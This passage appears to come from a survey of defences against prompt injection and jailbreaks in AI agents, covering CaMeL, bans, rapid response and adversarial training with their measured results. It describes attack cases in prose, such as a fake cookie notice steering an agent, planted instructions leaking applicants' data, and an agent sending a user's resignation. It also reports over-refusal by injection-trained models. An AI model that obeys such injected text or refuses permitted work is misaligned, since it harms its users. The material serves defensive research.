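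This design reportedly keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, and a task counted as completed if any of five plans worked. With a single plan, the agent completed 28%. A real user would need a way to pick the right plan, and a wrong one may already have changed files or sent messages.

Foerster and colleagues then attacked their own design with a method they call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan told the agent to deal with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's website. Policies are little help because a click at certain coordinates could do anything from closing a notice to deleting a file. Comparing the screen with the web page's code exposed the fake notice in one kind of advertisement but not in another.

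CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to a second agent that sends messages. The second agent's privileged model treats such a request as coming from its user, so it also followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

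The remedy is to pass instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. However, these attacks were weak, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence.

### Why limits on damage change the contest

In Wu and colleagues' game of disguises, the attacker wins by inventing more disguises than the defender can block. A plan with no step for opening the forecast blocks every disguise of the request to forward it, including those nobody has thought of yet. The defender has to build this design only once. Neither rewording the email nor resending it helps the attacker, because the chance of success is zero on every attempt. The attacker has to look for an attack that the design does not cover, such as a false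 summary, which will often be worth less to them.

Limits on damage are a form of self-insurance because they reduce the loss when an attack succeeds. Suppose a stranger can make 200 attempts to hijack an assistant, each with a 2% chance of success, and any success exposes documents worth $10,000. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 98%, so the expected loss is about $9,800. A filter that halves the success rate per attempt lowers this only to about $8,700. Without the filter, restricting the assistant to $1,000 worth of documents lowers the expected loss to about $980, even though the attacker is as likely to succeed as before.

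The protection is worth its cost only if attacks would succeed often enough without it. In the earlier example based on Amer and colleagues' formula, 5% of hostile uses succeeded, for an expected loss of 5 cents per use. Suppose a completed task is worth $2 to the user. If CaMeL lowers the completion rate by 7 percentage points, as in the original test, it costs 14 cents per task, which is more than it could save. It is worth using only if more than 14% of hostile uses would otherwise succeed. If the completion rate falls by 31 points, as on Gemini 2.5 Flash, that threshold rises to 62%. Builders can lower the cost by restricting only tasks that involve valuable data.

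### The objection from usefulness

The main objection to these designs is that the most useful agents need the permissions that the designs withhold. A coding agent, for example, has to read error messages and other people's comments, decide what to do about them, and run code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this objection. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and instead ask which narrower agents can be both useful and safe. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses do not fit its rule, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody to approve its actions.

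How much this matters depends on the work. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on data the agent finds while working. The sequence depended on such data in only 5% of the office tasks, which include email and calendars, but in about 43% of the banking and team-chat tasks. FIDES completed 59% of the office tasks, and an undefended agent completed 75%. Most of that gap must therefore come from GPT-4o's difficulty in working with hidden variables, which a better model could overcome. In banking and team chat, a better model would not be enough, because the builder would also need to foresee the choices the agent might face.

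The objection is fairly weak for an email assistant but strong for a coding agent or an agent that follows instructions in messages. Companies may still give all these agents broad permissions, because users notice a refused task immediately but may never notice a leak. David C fears that agents will repeat the history of SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases.

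An agent can sometimes have all three of Meta's properties if it never has them all at once. Meta gives the example of an agent that searches the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Such an agent could research competitors' prices and then compare them with the company's profit forecast. A malicious web page could still distort the comparison, but it could not make the agent leak the forecast.

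## Finding and repairing attacks after release

Developers can also look for attacks that still work after release and repair the system against them. A repair may stop an attack from working even if it took days to find, so the attacker does not always move last. How much this helps depends on whether developers can find the serious attacks before they do much harm.

### Why a large testing team can miss the attacker's bug

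Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) uses simple arithmetic to argue that this kind of contest favours the attacker. A program the size of Windows 2000 might have 1,000,000 bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to come across it. Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends it, has 10,000,000 hours. Testing turns up about one bug per thousand hours, so in a year Paddy finds one and Brian finds about 10,000. But those 10,000 are only 1% of the total, so Brian has almost certainly missed the one that Paddy found. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100,000,000 hours of testing, but the conclusion is the same.)

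The result changes little if only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy then needs 100 times as many hours to find a useful one, but Brian's chance of having found the same one is still 1%. Anderson saw more promise in a single fix that removes a large group of bugs, as a new compiler might, or in making the security-critical part of a program small enough to search completely. He doubted that software companies would keep that part small, because doing so makes applications harder to develop. Builders of agents have a similar reason to avoid strict designs such as CaMeL.

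The arithmetic also depends on all bugs being equally hard to find. Suppose the program has another 1,000 bugs that take only a million hours each to find. Together they turn up as often as the million obscure ones, so about half of Paddy's finds will be these easier bugs, nearly all of which Brian will already have found. A large testing team is therefore most useful when attackers tend to find the easy attacks first.

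### Learning from the attacks that happen

A defender who cannot find every weakness in advance can still respond to the ones that attackers use. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) compares such a defender with one who knows the whole system and commits to the best fixed plan. In the model, the reactive defender divides a budget among the routes into a system, and each unit spent on a route raises the attacker's cost of using it. In each round, the attacker sees the current division and chooses a route. The defender then learns which route was attacked and moves some of the budget there.

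For example, an email assistant might receive text through email, the calendar and shared documents. The defender divides the budget in proportion to the routes' weights, which start equal, and raises a route's weight by 25% after each attack through it. The share spent on documents rises from a third to 38% after one attack through them, and to 60% after five in a row. Moving the whole budget to documents after the first attack would be a mistake, because the attacker could then use the undefended calendar.

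The main theorem limits how much the attacker gains from the defender's initial ignorance. Let B be the budget, E the number of routes and T the number of rounds. If all routes are equally hard to defend (with unit cost), the attacker's average profit per round exceeds its profit against the best fixed plan by at most

B × √(ln E / 2T) + B × (ln E + 1) / T.

With ten routes, this is 14% of the budget after 100 rounds and about 1% after 10,000. The result holds even if the attacker knows the defender's rule or behaves irrationally.

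A learning defender can also do much better than a fixed plan based on a wrong guess. If thieves value only one of ten databases and the defender does not know which, a fixed plan has to protect all ten equally. A learning defender soon finds out from the attacks which one it is and concentrates on protecting it.

Barth and colleagues assume that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can reallocate the budget without loss, and that the defender sees every attack afterwards. A company can often adjust a filter quickly, but retraining a model takes longer, so the budget may be hard to reallocate. The theorem also guarantees only that the defender will do nearly as well as the best fixed division of the budget. If even that division leaves attacks profitable, learning from past attacks will not make them unprofitable.

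### How long it takes to repair everything

Majumdar and Chavan ask when repeated testing and repair will eventually stop every attack. They assume a fixed list of N attacks, and that in each round, every attack that still works has a probability of at least e of being discovered, whatever happened before. They also assume that every discovery leads to a working repair and that no later update undoes the repair.

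An attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − e)^t, so the chance that any of the N attacks survives is at most N × (1 − e)^t. This falls to d or less after

ln(N/d) / e

rounds. With a million attacks, a discovery chance of 0.001 per round and d = 0.01, the defender has a 99% chance of having repaired everything after ln(100,000,000) / 0.001, or 18,421 rounds. A list a million times as long would take only 75% more rounds, but halving the discovery chance would double the number. The time therefore depends much more on how hard the attacks are to find than on how many there are.

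This is consistent with Anderson. Brian has a 1% chance per year of finding any given bug, so by the same formula he would need about 1,840 years, even if the company fixed every bug he reported.

A discovery chance of 0.001 also implies a lot of testing, since testers would find about 1,000 of the million attacks in the first round. If they drew one attack at random each round, including ones they had already repaired, they would need about 14.4 million rounds on average to find them all. But if the attacks fell into 1,000 families of 1,000, and one repair stopped a whole family, the average would drop to about 7,500 rounds. Anderson hoped a better compiler would help defenders in the same way.

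### New attacks and lost repairs

The guarantee fails if the list of possible attacks keeps growing. A new tool gives attackers another place to put text, and a model that accepts longer documents also accepts longer attacks. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender will still repair each attack eventually, as long as testers keep having a chance to find it, but there may never be a time when all the attacks have been repaired. In their simplest example, the attacks form an endless numbered list and the defender repairs one per round, so infinitely many always remain even though each is eventually repaired.

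Many attacks can stay open even when new ones appear at a steady rate. If 100 new attacks become possible in each round, and each open attack has a 0.001 chance of discovery per round, an attack stays open for 1,000 rounds on average. The number of open attacks then settles at around 100,000.

Repairs can also stop working, because further training can weaken what a model learned earlier. Majumdar and Chavan recommend testing each update on a growing collection of past attacks that it must block and harmless messages that it must allow. Without the harmless messages, a filter that blocked everything would pass.

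One retest is not enough to confirm a repair, because an attack that still works 5% of the time will fail a single retest 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that an attack's success rate is below 1%, a tester would have to see it fail 299 times in a row.

### Spending on discovery or on repair

Majumdar and Chavan also ask how a company should divide its spending between finding attacks early and repairing the system quickly once someone has used one. The company chooses a discovery rate m and a repair rate μ. The attacker sees both and decides how hard to search. Let v be what a working attack earns per unit of time, r the rate at which a unit of search effort finds one, and c the cost of that effort. Searching is not worthwhile if

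m × μ ≥ vr/c.

Otherwise the attacker finds and uses the attack first with probability 1 − √(mμc/(vr)).

The table applies their formulas to one of their illustrative cases. The discovery and repair rates both start at 1, vr/c is 4, and the company loses 8 for each unit of time that the attack remains usable. Raising the discovery rate by one unit costs 1.5, and raising the repair rate by one unit costs 2. Each row shows the cheapest choice of its kind.

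| What the company pays for | Chance that the attacker succeeds | Average time compromised | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 50% | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Faster discovery | 33% | 0.33 | 3.83 |
| Faster repair | 36% | 0.22 | 3.03 |
| Both | 33% | 0.20 | 3.03 |
| Enough of both to deter the attacker | 0% | 0 | 3.43 |

Faster repair brings nearly all the benefit here because it shortens each compromise and makes searching for attacks less profitable. The company could deter the attacker completely, but its total cost would be higher than with faster repair alone.

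The result assumes that harm builds up over time, as it does when criminals use an attack on one customer after another. A quick repair then protects the customers they have not yet reached. The assumption fails for the theft of a single profit forecast, because the attacker has the whole forecast after the first success.

### Waiting to see what attackers do

It can even be rational to leave known weaknesses open at first. In the "iterated weakest link" model of Böhme and Moore (2010), the attacker knows exactly what each attack costs, but the defender has only a rough idea. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest remaining attack if it is profitable, and the defender can then block it.

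British banks faced this kind of uncertainty when they introduced cards with chips and PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as they expected, but they did not foresee how quickly criminals would start using cloned cards in foreign cash machines and stolen card details in online purchases.

The table shows Böhme and Moore's results for 25 possible attacks, each costing the defender $25,000 when it succeeds. It compares a defender who must buy all protection at the start with one who can add more later.

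| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought, one chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At an uncertainty of 1, a defender who can wait suffers more than twice as many attacks as one with only one chance to buy protection, but earns a higher return on security spending (53% compared with 31%) because less of the money goes to unnecessary defences. At high uncertainty, the defender with only one chance buys no protection, while the one who can wait still buys some. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work before release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and makes attacks more expensive.

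These calculations include only the defender's own losses, as Böhme and Moore point out. A company that releases an agent early and waits for attacks may save money while its customers bear most of the damage. This approach is easier to justify if the company compensates its customers, or if early users know about the risk and have little to lose.

### Repairs that cover more than one wording

How well this works for language models depends on how many attacks one repair can stop. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Rapid Response* using six families of jailbreak, including ciphers and conversations that move gradually towards a forbidden subject. They gave the defender one successful example from each family. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per family, aimed at various harmful requests, and the researchers retrained a filter on them.

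Averaged over three models, the new filter lowered the success rate of attacks from the same families by 99.6%, and of altered versions, such as those using a different cipher, by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Training the filter on the full set of imitations, rather than only on the original examples, reduced the success rate of both kinds of attack combined from 12% to about 1.3%.

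A narrower repair, blocking text patterns written by a language model, cut the success rate of attacks from the same families by a factor of at least 15. But it lost much more of its effect on altered versions of those attacks than the retrained filter did.

Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions of the attacks themselves, so they did not test attackers who study the new filter and adapt to it. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method may find ways around it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise harmful answers after sending them. The models are now old, but the experiment shows that one reported attack can be enough to block many similar ones.

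### Finding attacks before outsiders do

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for attacks on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections. Before settling on an attack, the model can try it on a simulated copy of the agent and see everything the agent does, including its reasoning. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outsiders, so its model has an advantage over outside attackers.

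The attacker found a new class of injection, and OpenAI responded by retraining the model and strengthening the safeguards around it. Some of the strategies the attacker discovered had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. That is encouraging for the defender, but it also shows that different testers find different attacks, as Anderson assumed. The announcement doesn't give attack success rates before and after the repair, so it does not show how well the repair worked.

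OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that a later attacker of this kind succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, while human testers succeeded in 13%. An early version of the attacker discovered a class of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that OpenAI had trained to resist such attacks.

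A rate of 9% would still give an attacker a 61% chance of success within ten independent attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol does much better against the finished GPT-Red's direct injections, failing 0.05% of the time. But the model was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this figure is weak evidence of how it would do against a different attacker.

A weakness can remain after it is found. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. New safeguards were still being tested when OpenAI published the results.

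Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting attacks, add testers. Peng and colleagues expect early discovery to work best when most of the people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. Unlike extra testing hours, a bounty can also persuade an attacker to sell the bug that the defender missed, if it pays more than the attacker could gain by using the bug. The top prize of $15,000 in Anthropic's test of its prototype Constitutional Classifiers might outbid a thief who wants one $10,000 document, but probably not one who can use the same attack on hundreds of companies.

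### Bans and rate limits

A provider can also cut attackers off after suspicious attempts, without repairing the model. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gandalf the Red* with data from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,402 players.

Their model, D-SEC, treats attackers and honest users as separate groups whose messages come in sessions. Security is the share of attackers' sessions in which every attack fails. Utility is the share of honest sessions that finish without a block. The developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and tries to maximise

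(1 − λ) × security + λ × utility.

For example, a strict rule might stop 90% of attackers and let 80% of honest sessions finish, while a looser one stops 60% and lets 99% finish. The strict rule is better if security gets more than about 39% of the weight.

In Pfister and colleagues' analysis, ending a session after three flagged messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the fixed defences. The rule works because the filter flags most attackers' failed attempts before they succeed. An attacker gets 3.3 attempts per session on average if the filter flags 90% of their messages, and 60 if it flags 5%.

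Honest users can trigger the limit too. In a 20-message session, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of messages would cut off about one honest user in 1,000, and one that wrongly flags 10% would cut off about one in three. Pfister and colleagues found that the rule made honest sessions less likely to finish, but they had to build these sessions from unrelated prompts, so they could not measure the effect on real users. The players also faced older OpenAI models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

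Ending a session achieves little if the attacker can start another one. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, which takes about 42 sessions at 3.3 attempts per session. If the provider bans the account after each session, the attacker needs about 42 accounts. The protection then depends mainly on how hard it is to get new accounts and whether the provider can tell that the same person is behind them.

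Account bans work better against jailbreaks than against prompt injections, because in a prompt injection the account belongs to the victim. The provider has to block the sender or the web page instead, and an attacker can often replace those easily. Soon after Atlas launched, users posted examples of injections against it, and OpenAI's security chief then described systems for quickly detecting and blocking "attack campaigns" (Fortune, 2025). Such systems can stop an email sent to thousands of people once a few have received it, but they are less useful against one written for a single company.

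### Hidden attacks and permanent damage

Defenders can respond only to attacks that someone notices, and a good prompt injection may leave no visible sign. Most scenarios in the Arena required the agent to hide what it had done. Hidden attacks are a serious problem for Barth and colleagues' defender, who spends nothing on a route until an attack has come through it. If attackers hide their use of the calendar, the defender will spend the whole budget on other routes.

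Testing before an attack avoids part of this problem, because testers know what they planted and can check what the agent did. If a company relies only on incident reports and notices a tenth of successful attacks, its chance of discovery is a tenth of what it would be if it noticed them all, and Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives ten times as many rounds. Incident reports also come too late to protect the first victims.

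Some of those victims cannot recover what they lost. In OpenAI's demonstration of an attack on Atlas, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a malicious email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Repairing the agent afterward protects later users, but the resignation has already been sent. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend against relying on rapid response alone when a single failure can do serious harm. Barth and colleagues make the same exception for catastrophic attacks, after which defenders may not get another chance to respond.

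A quick repair can save much more money with one attack than with another that does similar damage. If an attack costs 50 users a day $200 each, repairing it in two days instead of 20 saves $180,000. If another attack steals one company's $100,000 forecast on the first day, the faster repair saves nothing. Atlas asks users to confirm some important actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase, so even the first victim has a chance to stop the attack.

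## Adversarial training

A developer who learns of a new attack often repairs the model by training it further on examples of that attack. Adversarial training makes this a regular part of building the model, as the developer repeatedly searches for attacks that work on the current version and trains the model to resist them. *SoK* counts adversarial training among the most common defences against jailbreaks. It adds very little computation when the model runs, but the developer has to repeat it for every new model, which takes a lot of computation.

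### The training objective

The aim is to find the weights that do best under the worst attack:

min_θ E_x [ max_{a ∈ S} L(θ, x, a) ].

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a task from ordinary use, a is an attack, and S is the set of attacks the developer considers. The loss L is high when the model does badly, for example when an email assistant forwards the profit forecast or fails to write the summary the user wanted. The inner part picks the attack with the highest loss for each task. E_x averages these worst cases over all tasks, and the outer part picks the weights with the lowest average. This is the minimax problem of the Stackelberg game again, with the weights as the defender's move.

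Nobody can try every attack or every setting of the weights, so developers approximate the solution in a loop. They take a batch of tasks, search for the attack that does the most damage to the current model on each one, and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss. Then they search again, because a different attack may do the most damage after the weights change.

Training on a fixed list of attacks omits the search for new attacks after each round of training. Suppose an assistant obeys 60% of injections that pose as a notice from the IT department and 40% of those that pose as a step in the user's task. A developer who collects only the most successful attacks will train on fake IT notices. This might cut the notices' success rate to 2%, and results on similar notices would look excellent, but an attacker who switches to fake task steps may still succeed 40% of the time. A developer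 who searches again after training will find the fake task steps, train on them, and check whether fake IT notices have started to work again. MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers failed in this way when Nasr and colleagues attacked them with methods missing from their training data.

In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out the minimax objective for image classifiers, which minimizes the classifier's loss under the worst attack in a set S, and gave a practical way to train on it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that most later work on images considered only changes of limited size. The training protects only against attacks in S. If S contains pictures in which each pixel has changed by at most 8 steps, the classifier is not trained to resist a rotated picture or one with a sticker on it. Even within S, the protection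 depends on how well the search for the worst attack succeeds.

For text, S is in practice whatever the developer's attacker can generate, so the quality of that attacker limits what the training can achieve.

### People against a filter

Ziegler and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried adversarial training on text without limiting the attacks. Their system added a sentence to a three-sentence story, and a small language model filtered out continuations in which a character got hurt. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers retrained the filter on these stories. The training data included 1,492 examples written by hand, 12,514 automatic paraphrases of such examples, and 4,904 written with a tool that highlighted the most important words and suggested replacements.

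The final filter held up well against examples that had fooled earlier versions, but finding a new example that fooled it took only about twice as long. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On ordinary stories, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training.

A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor indicator of how quickly an attacker can cause a failure. The 2,447 injuries were spread over about 100,000 story snippets. At ten seconds per snippet, someone reading at random would need about 140 hours to find one that the untrained filter had missed, while a contractor trying to fool the same filter needed 20 minutes.

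The balance of effort also favoured the attacker. If each of the 6,396 examples that people wrote took ten minutes, the contractors spent about 1,070 hours to add 13 minutes to each later attack made with the tool. Attackers would lose as much time only after about 4,900 new attacks. The developer of a widely used model might face that many, but attackers would lose less time if they found a few attacks that worked and shared them.

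The remaining failures did become milder. In a small sample, the worst example that got past the original filter revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that got past the final filter only implied that someone's father had died. However, the researchers, who approached the task differently from the contractors, could still get direct injuries past their filters.

### Training the attacker and defender together

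Human attackers are slow, so later methods use language models to write the attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains one model as both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. The defender is guaranteed to give a safe answer to anything the attacker sends only if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, and "safe" means just that the model scoring the answers accepts them. The method, Self-RedTeam, reduced attack success rates by up to 95%.

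Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue for using separate models as attacker and defender, because a model that writes good attacks on request is itself unsafe. They also reject a zero-sum game, because an attacker that gains whenever the defender does badly can win by making it produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about real attacks.

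Each round of AdvGame training starts with a harmful or harmless request. The attacker rewords it in two ways, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge model discards rewordings that change the meaning, then compares the answers to the rest in pairs, since language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one. On harmful requests, the defender's goal is to offer safe, related information, and the attacker's is to get full compliance. On harmless requests, the defender's goal is to help, and the attacker's is to provoke a refusal. Both models learn from every comparison, so the attacks keep changing as the defender improves.

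The table shows attack success rates for two small open models before and after this training. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly, while GCG uses gradients to choose gibberish to add to the request. All three attacks adapted to the model being tested, and none was used in the training.

| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
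| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| Fixed list of public jailbreaks | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |

The protection carried over well to new attackers that write ordinary language and less well to those that write gibberish. AdvGame penalises its attacker for straying from normal text, so gibberish hardly appears in the set S that the defender trains on. But on Llama, the public jailbreaks, which are also in ordinary language, worked nearly as often as before. Protection can therefore transfer poorly even between attacks that look alike to a person.

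Self-RedTeam did much worse than AdvGame against PAIR and TAP, but about as well against GCG and better against the public jailbreaks on Llama. It lowered PAIR's success rate on Qwen only from 45.0% to 37.2%, which suggests that the 95% figure comes from a favourable case.

Paulus and colleagues also measured the benefit of training against an attacker that keeps learning. Jailbreaks from one fixed collection succeeded 16.6% of the time against a Qwen model trained with an attacker that had learned only the required format, compared with 8.5% when both sides learned. On another collection the rates were nearly the same, 5.1% and 4.7%.

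Training took at most 48 hours on 16 processors, or about $2,300 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. Training a large commercial model would cost far more. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed, but Llama's compliance with harmless requests fell from 98.8% to 69.9% in one test, while rising slightly in another. The experiments covered only jailbreaks, so they do not show whether agents trained this way would resist prompt injection or still do their work.

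### Attackers that AI companies train

OpenAI has applied self-play to prompt injection in its commercial models. Its attacker, GPT-Red, trained alongside a varied group of defender models. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red is rewarded for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting. GMagazine, a technology site, adds that the defenders are also rewarded for completing their work. Without that additional reward, a defender could win by refusing everything.

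OpenAI reports that on its hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six times as many to succeed. Other differences between the two models may account for part of the gain. The benchmark also doesn't cover injections that reach an agent indirectly, such as through a stranger's email.

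GPT-Red's training was also far more expensive than AdvGame's. GMagazine reports that it used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage in which a model learns how to behave, after it has learned from general text. Only a few companies could afford this, though the cost per user may be small.

OpenAI used an earlier attacker of this kind on its Atlas browser agent. The company concentrates training on the attacks that currently beat the agent, which are the ones the inner search of the training objective is meant to find. It chose reinforcement learning for the attacker because an attack may take tens or hundreds of steps, and its success may be clear only at the end. OpenAI still doubts that anyone will completely solve prompt injection.

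### Google's defence of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes adversarial training in more detail. The researchers first generated many conversations in which an agent uses tools and holds private data, such as a passport number. Three automated attackers then wrote injections to steal the data, and a fourth method turned these into many thousands more. To get examples of correct behaviour, the researchers added a warning about private information to the model's input and kept only answers that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on the results and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

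The training data included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool. The researchers then ran the three attackers from scratch against the new model, without outside safeguards. TAP and Actor-Critic write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random tokens. The table shows how often the best injection from each attacker obtained a passport number.

| Attacker and tool | Gemini 2.0, without the training | Gemini 2.5, with it |
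|---|---|---|
| TAP, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-Critic, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but the strongest attacker still nearly always succeeded through the calendar. A test with old attacks would have missed this. Another test replayed 1,799 prompts with injections written for Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were missing from the training. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%, so the training carried over to new tools as long as the attacker did not adapt.

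All three attackers had also supplied training data, so the results do not show how the model would do against a new attack method. The two models also differ in general ability. The researchers think this made the gains look smaller, because a model that follows instructions better can be easier to hijack.

Adversarial training did not visibly harm Gemini's ordinary performance, and Gemini scored as well as other leading models in a public comparison. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* presents this as evidence against the common view that such training always makes a model worse.

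A simple warning in the input defended against TAP better than adversarial training did in the calendar scenario. The warning lowered TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, and combining it with the training lowered the rate to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning told the model not to reveal private information, so it fitted this test exactly and could get in the way when a user wants to share such information.

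### How far one repair reaches

In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) study when training a model on known jailbreaks also protects it against others. In their game, an evaluator looks for jailbreaks, and a trainer retrains the model on each one found. Training on a prompt also protects the model against every prompt within a distance ε of it, and the trainer can make extra training examples by altering known attacks.

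In the simplest case, the attacks lie on a circle with a circumference of 1. Suppose there are five, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the trainer can alter an attack by moving it a third of the way round. Let ε be 0.08. After the evaluator has used the attacks at 0 and 0.2, the trainer trains on both and on copies moved to about 0.33 and 0.53. These copies are within ε of 0.4 and 0.6, so training on them stops the attacks there before the evaluator tries them. Only the attack at 0.8 still works, so the evaluator succeeds three times in all. If ε is 0.05, the copies are too far from the other attacks to stop them, and all five succeed.

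With p equally spaced attacks and moves of 1/q of the circle, the critical distance is

ε* = gcd(p, q) / (pq),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. In the example it is 1/15, or about 0.067. Below this distance, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Real prompts do not lie on a circle, but the example shows how a small difference in how far training generalises can decide whether extra examples help at all.

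The researchers then trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 47 jailbreak prompts and tested them on 2,999 others. In all three, refusals depended strongly on how close a prompt was to the nearest training example, measured using the model's own numerical representations of the text. The training therefore protected the models only against prompts similar to those examples. Their general ability hardly changed.

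This training was very light and used very few prompts, and a commercial developer with thousands of varied attacks should cover much more. Peng and colleagues, for example, retrained a filter on 1,000 imitations of each attack, and it also stopped most altered versions. The imitations served the same purpose as the moved copies on the circle. But more variety may not be enough if it is the wrong kind. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* tested jailbreaks that use simple rules to change a text's form while keeping it readable, and found that safety training is highly specific to the format of its examples.

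### Damage to an agent's ordinary work

The resistance a model learns in training can also carry over to text that is not an attack. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave 97 AgentDojo tasks to agents whose models had been trained with one of three methods to resist prompt injection. They added attack-like phrases to some of the tool results, but the agents took their first step before reading any of these phrases.

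| Model | Training against injection | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 97% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 23% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaSecAlign | 95% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 98% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 24% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 54% | 1% |

When a user asked for a report in the documents folder, a model trained with SecAlign replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed a tool for doing so. Li and Zhao argue that such failures repeat until the agent runs out of steps. Mistral with SecAlign ran out of steps in 99% of tasks. But Llama with StruQ failed at the first step in 77% of tasks and still completed 80%, so agents can often recover.

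Their explanation is that the models learned to react to words such as "override" and "bypass", which are common in training examples of attacks and rare in the harmless ones. On Llama 3, StruQ refused 70% of a set of harmless technical passages containing such words, and SecAlign refused 25%. Attacks that avoided the words often got through.

The evidence that the training reduced security is much weaker. Llama 3 refused 83% of 289 attacks without a defence, 37% with StruQ and 27% with SecAlign. But Li and Zhao chose 160 of these attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had not, and the other 129 because they had beaten several defences. The results therefore show that some attacks can work on a defended model after failing on an undefended one, but they cannot show how common such attacks are.

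MetaSecAlign, the newest of the three methods, had almost no effect on the number of tasks the agent completed. It relies on the agent's builder to label untrusted text. In a larger test, it refused 80% of attacks with the label and 68% without it. The builder can label everything a tool returns, which answers Li and Zhao's objection that the builder would need to know which text is malicious. When they labelled tool results this way, the agent completed 90% of its tasks.

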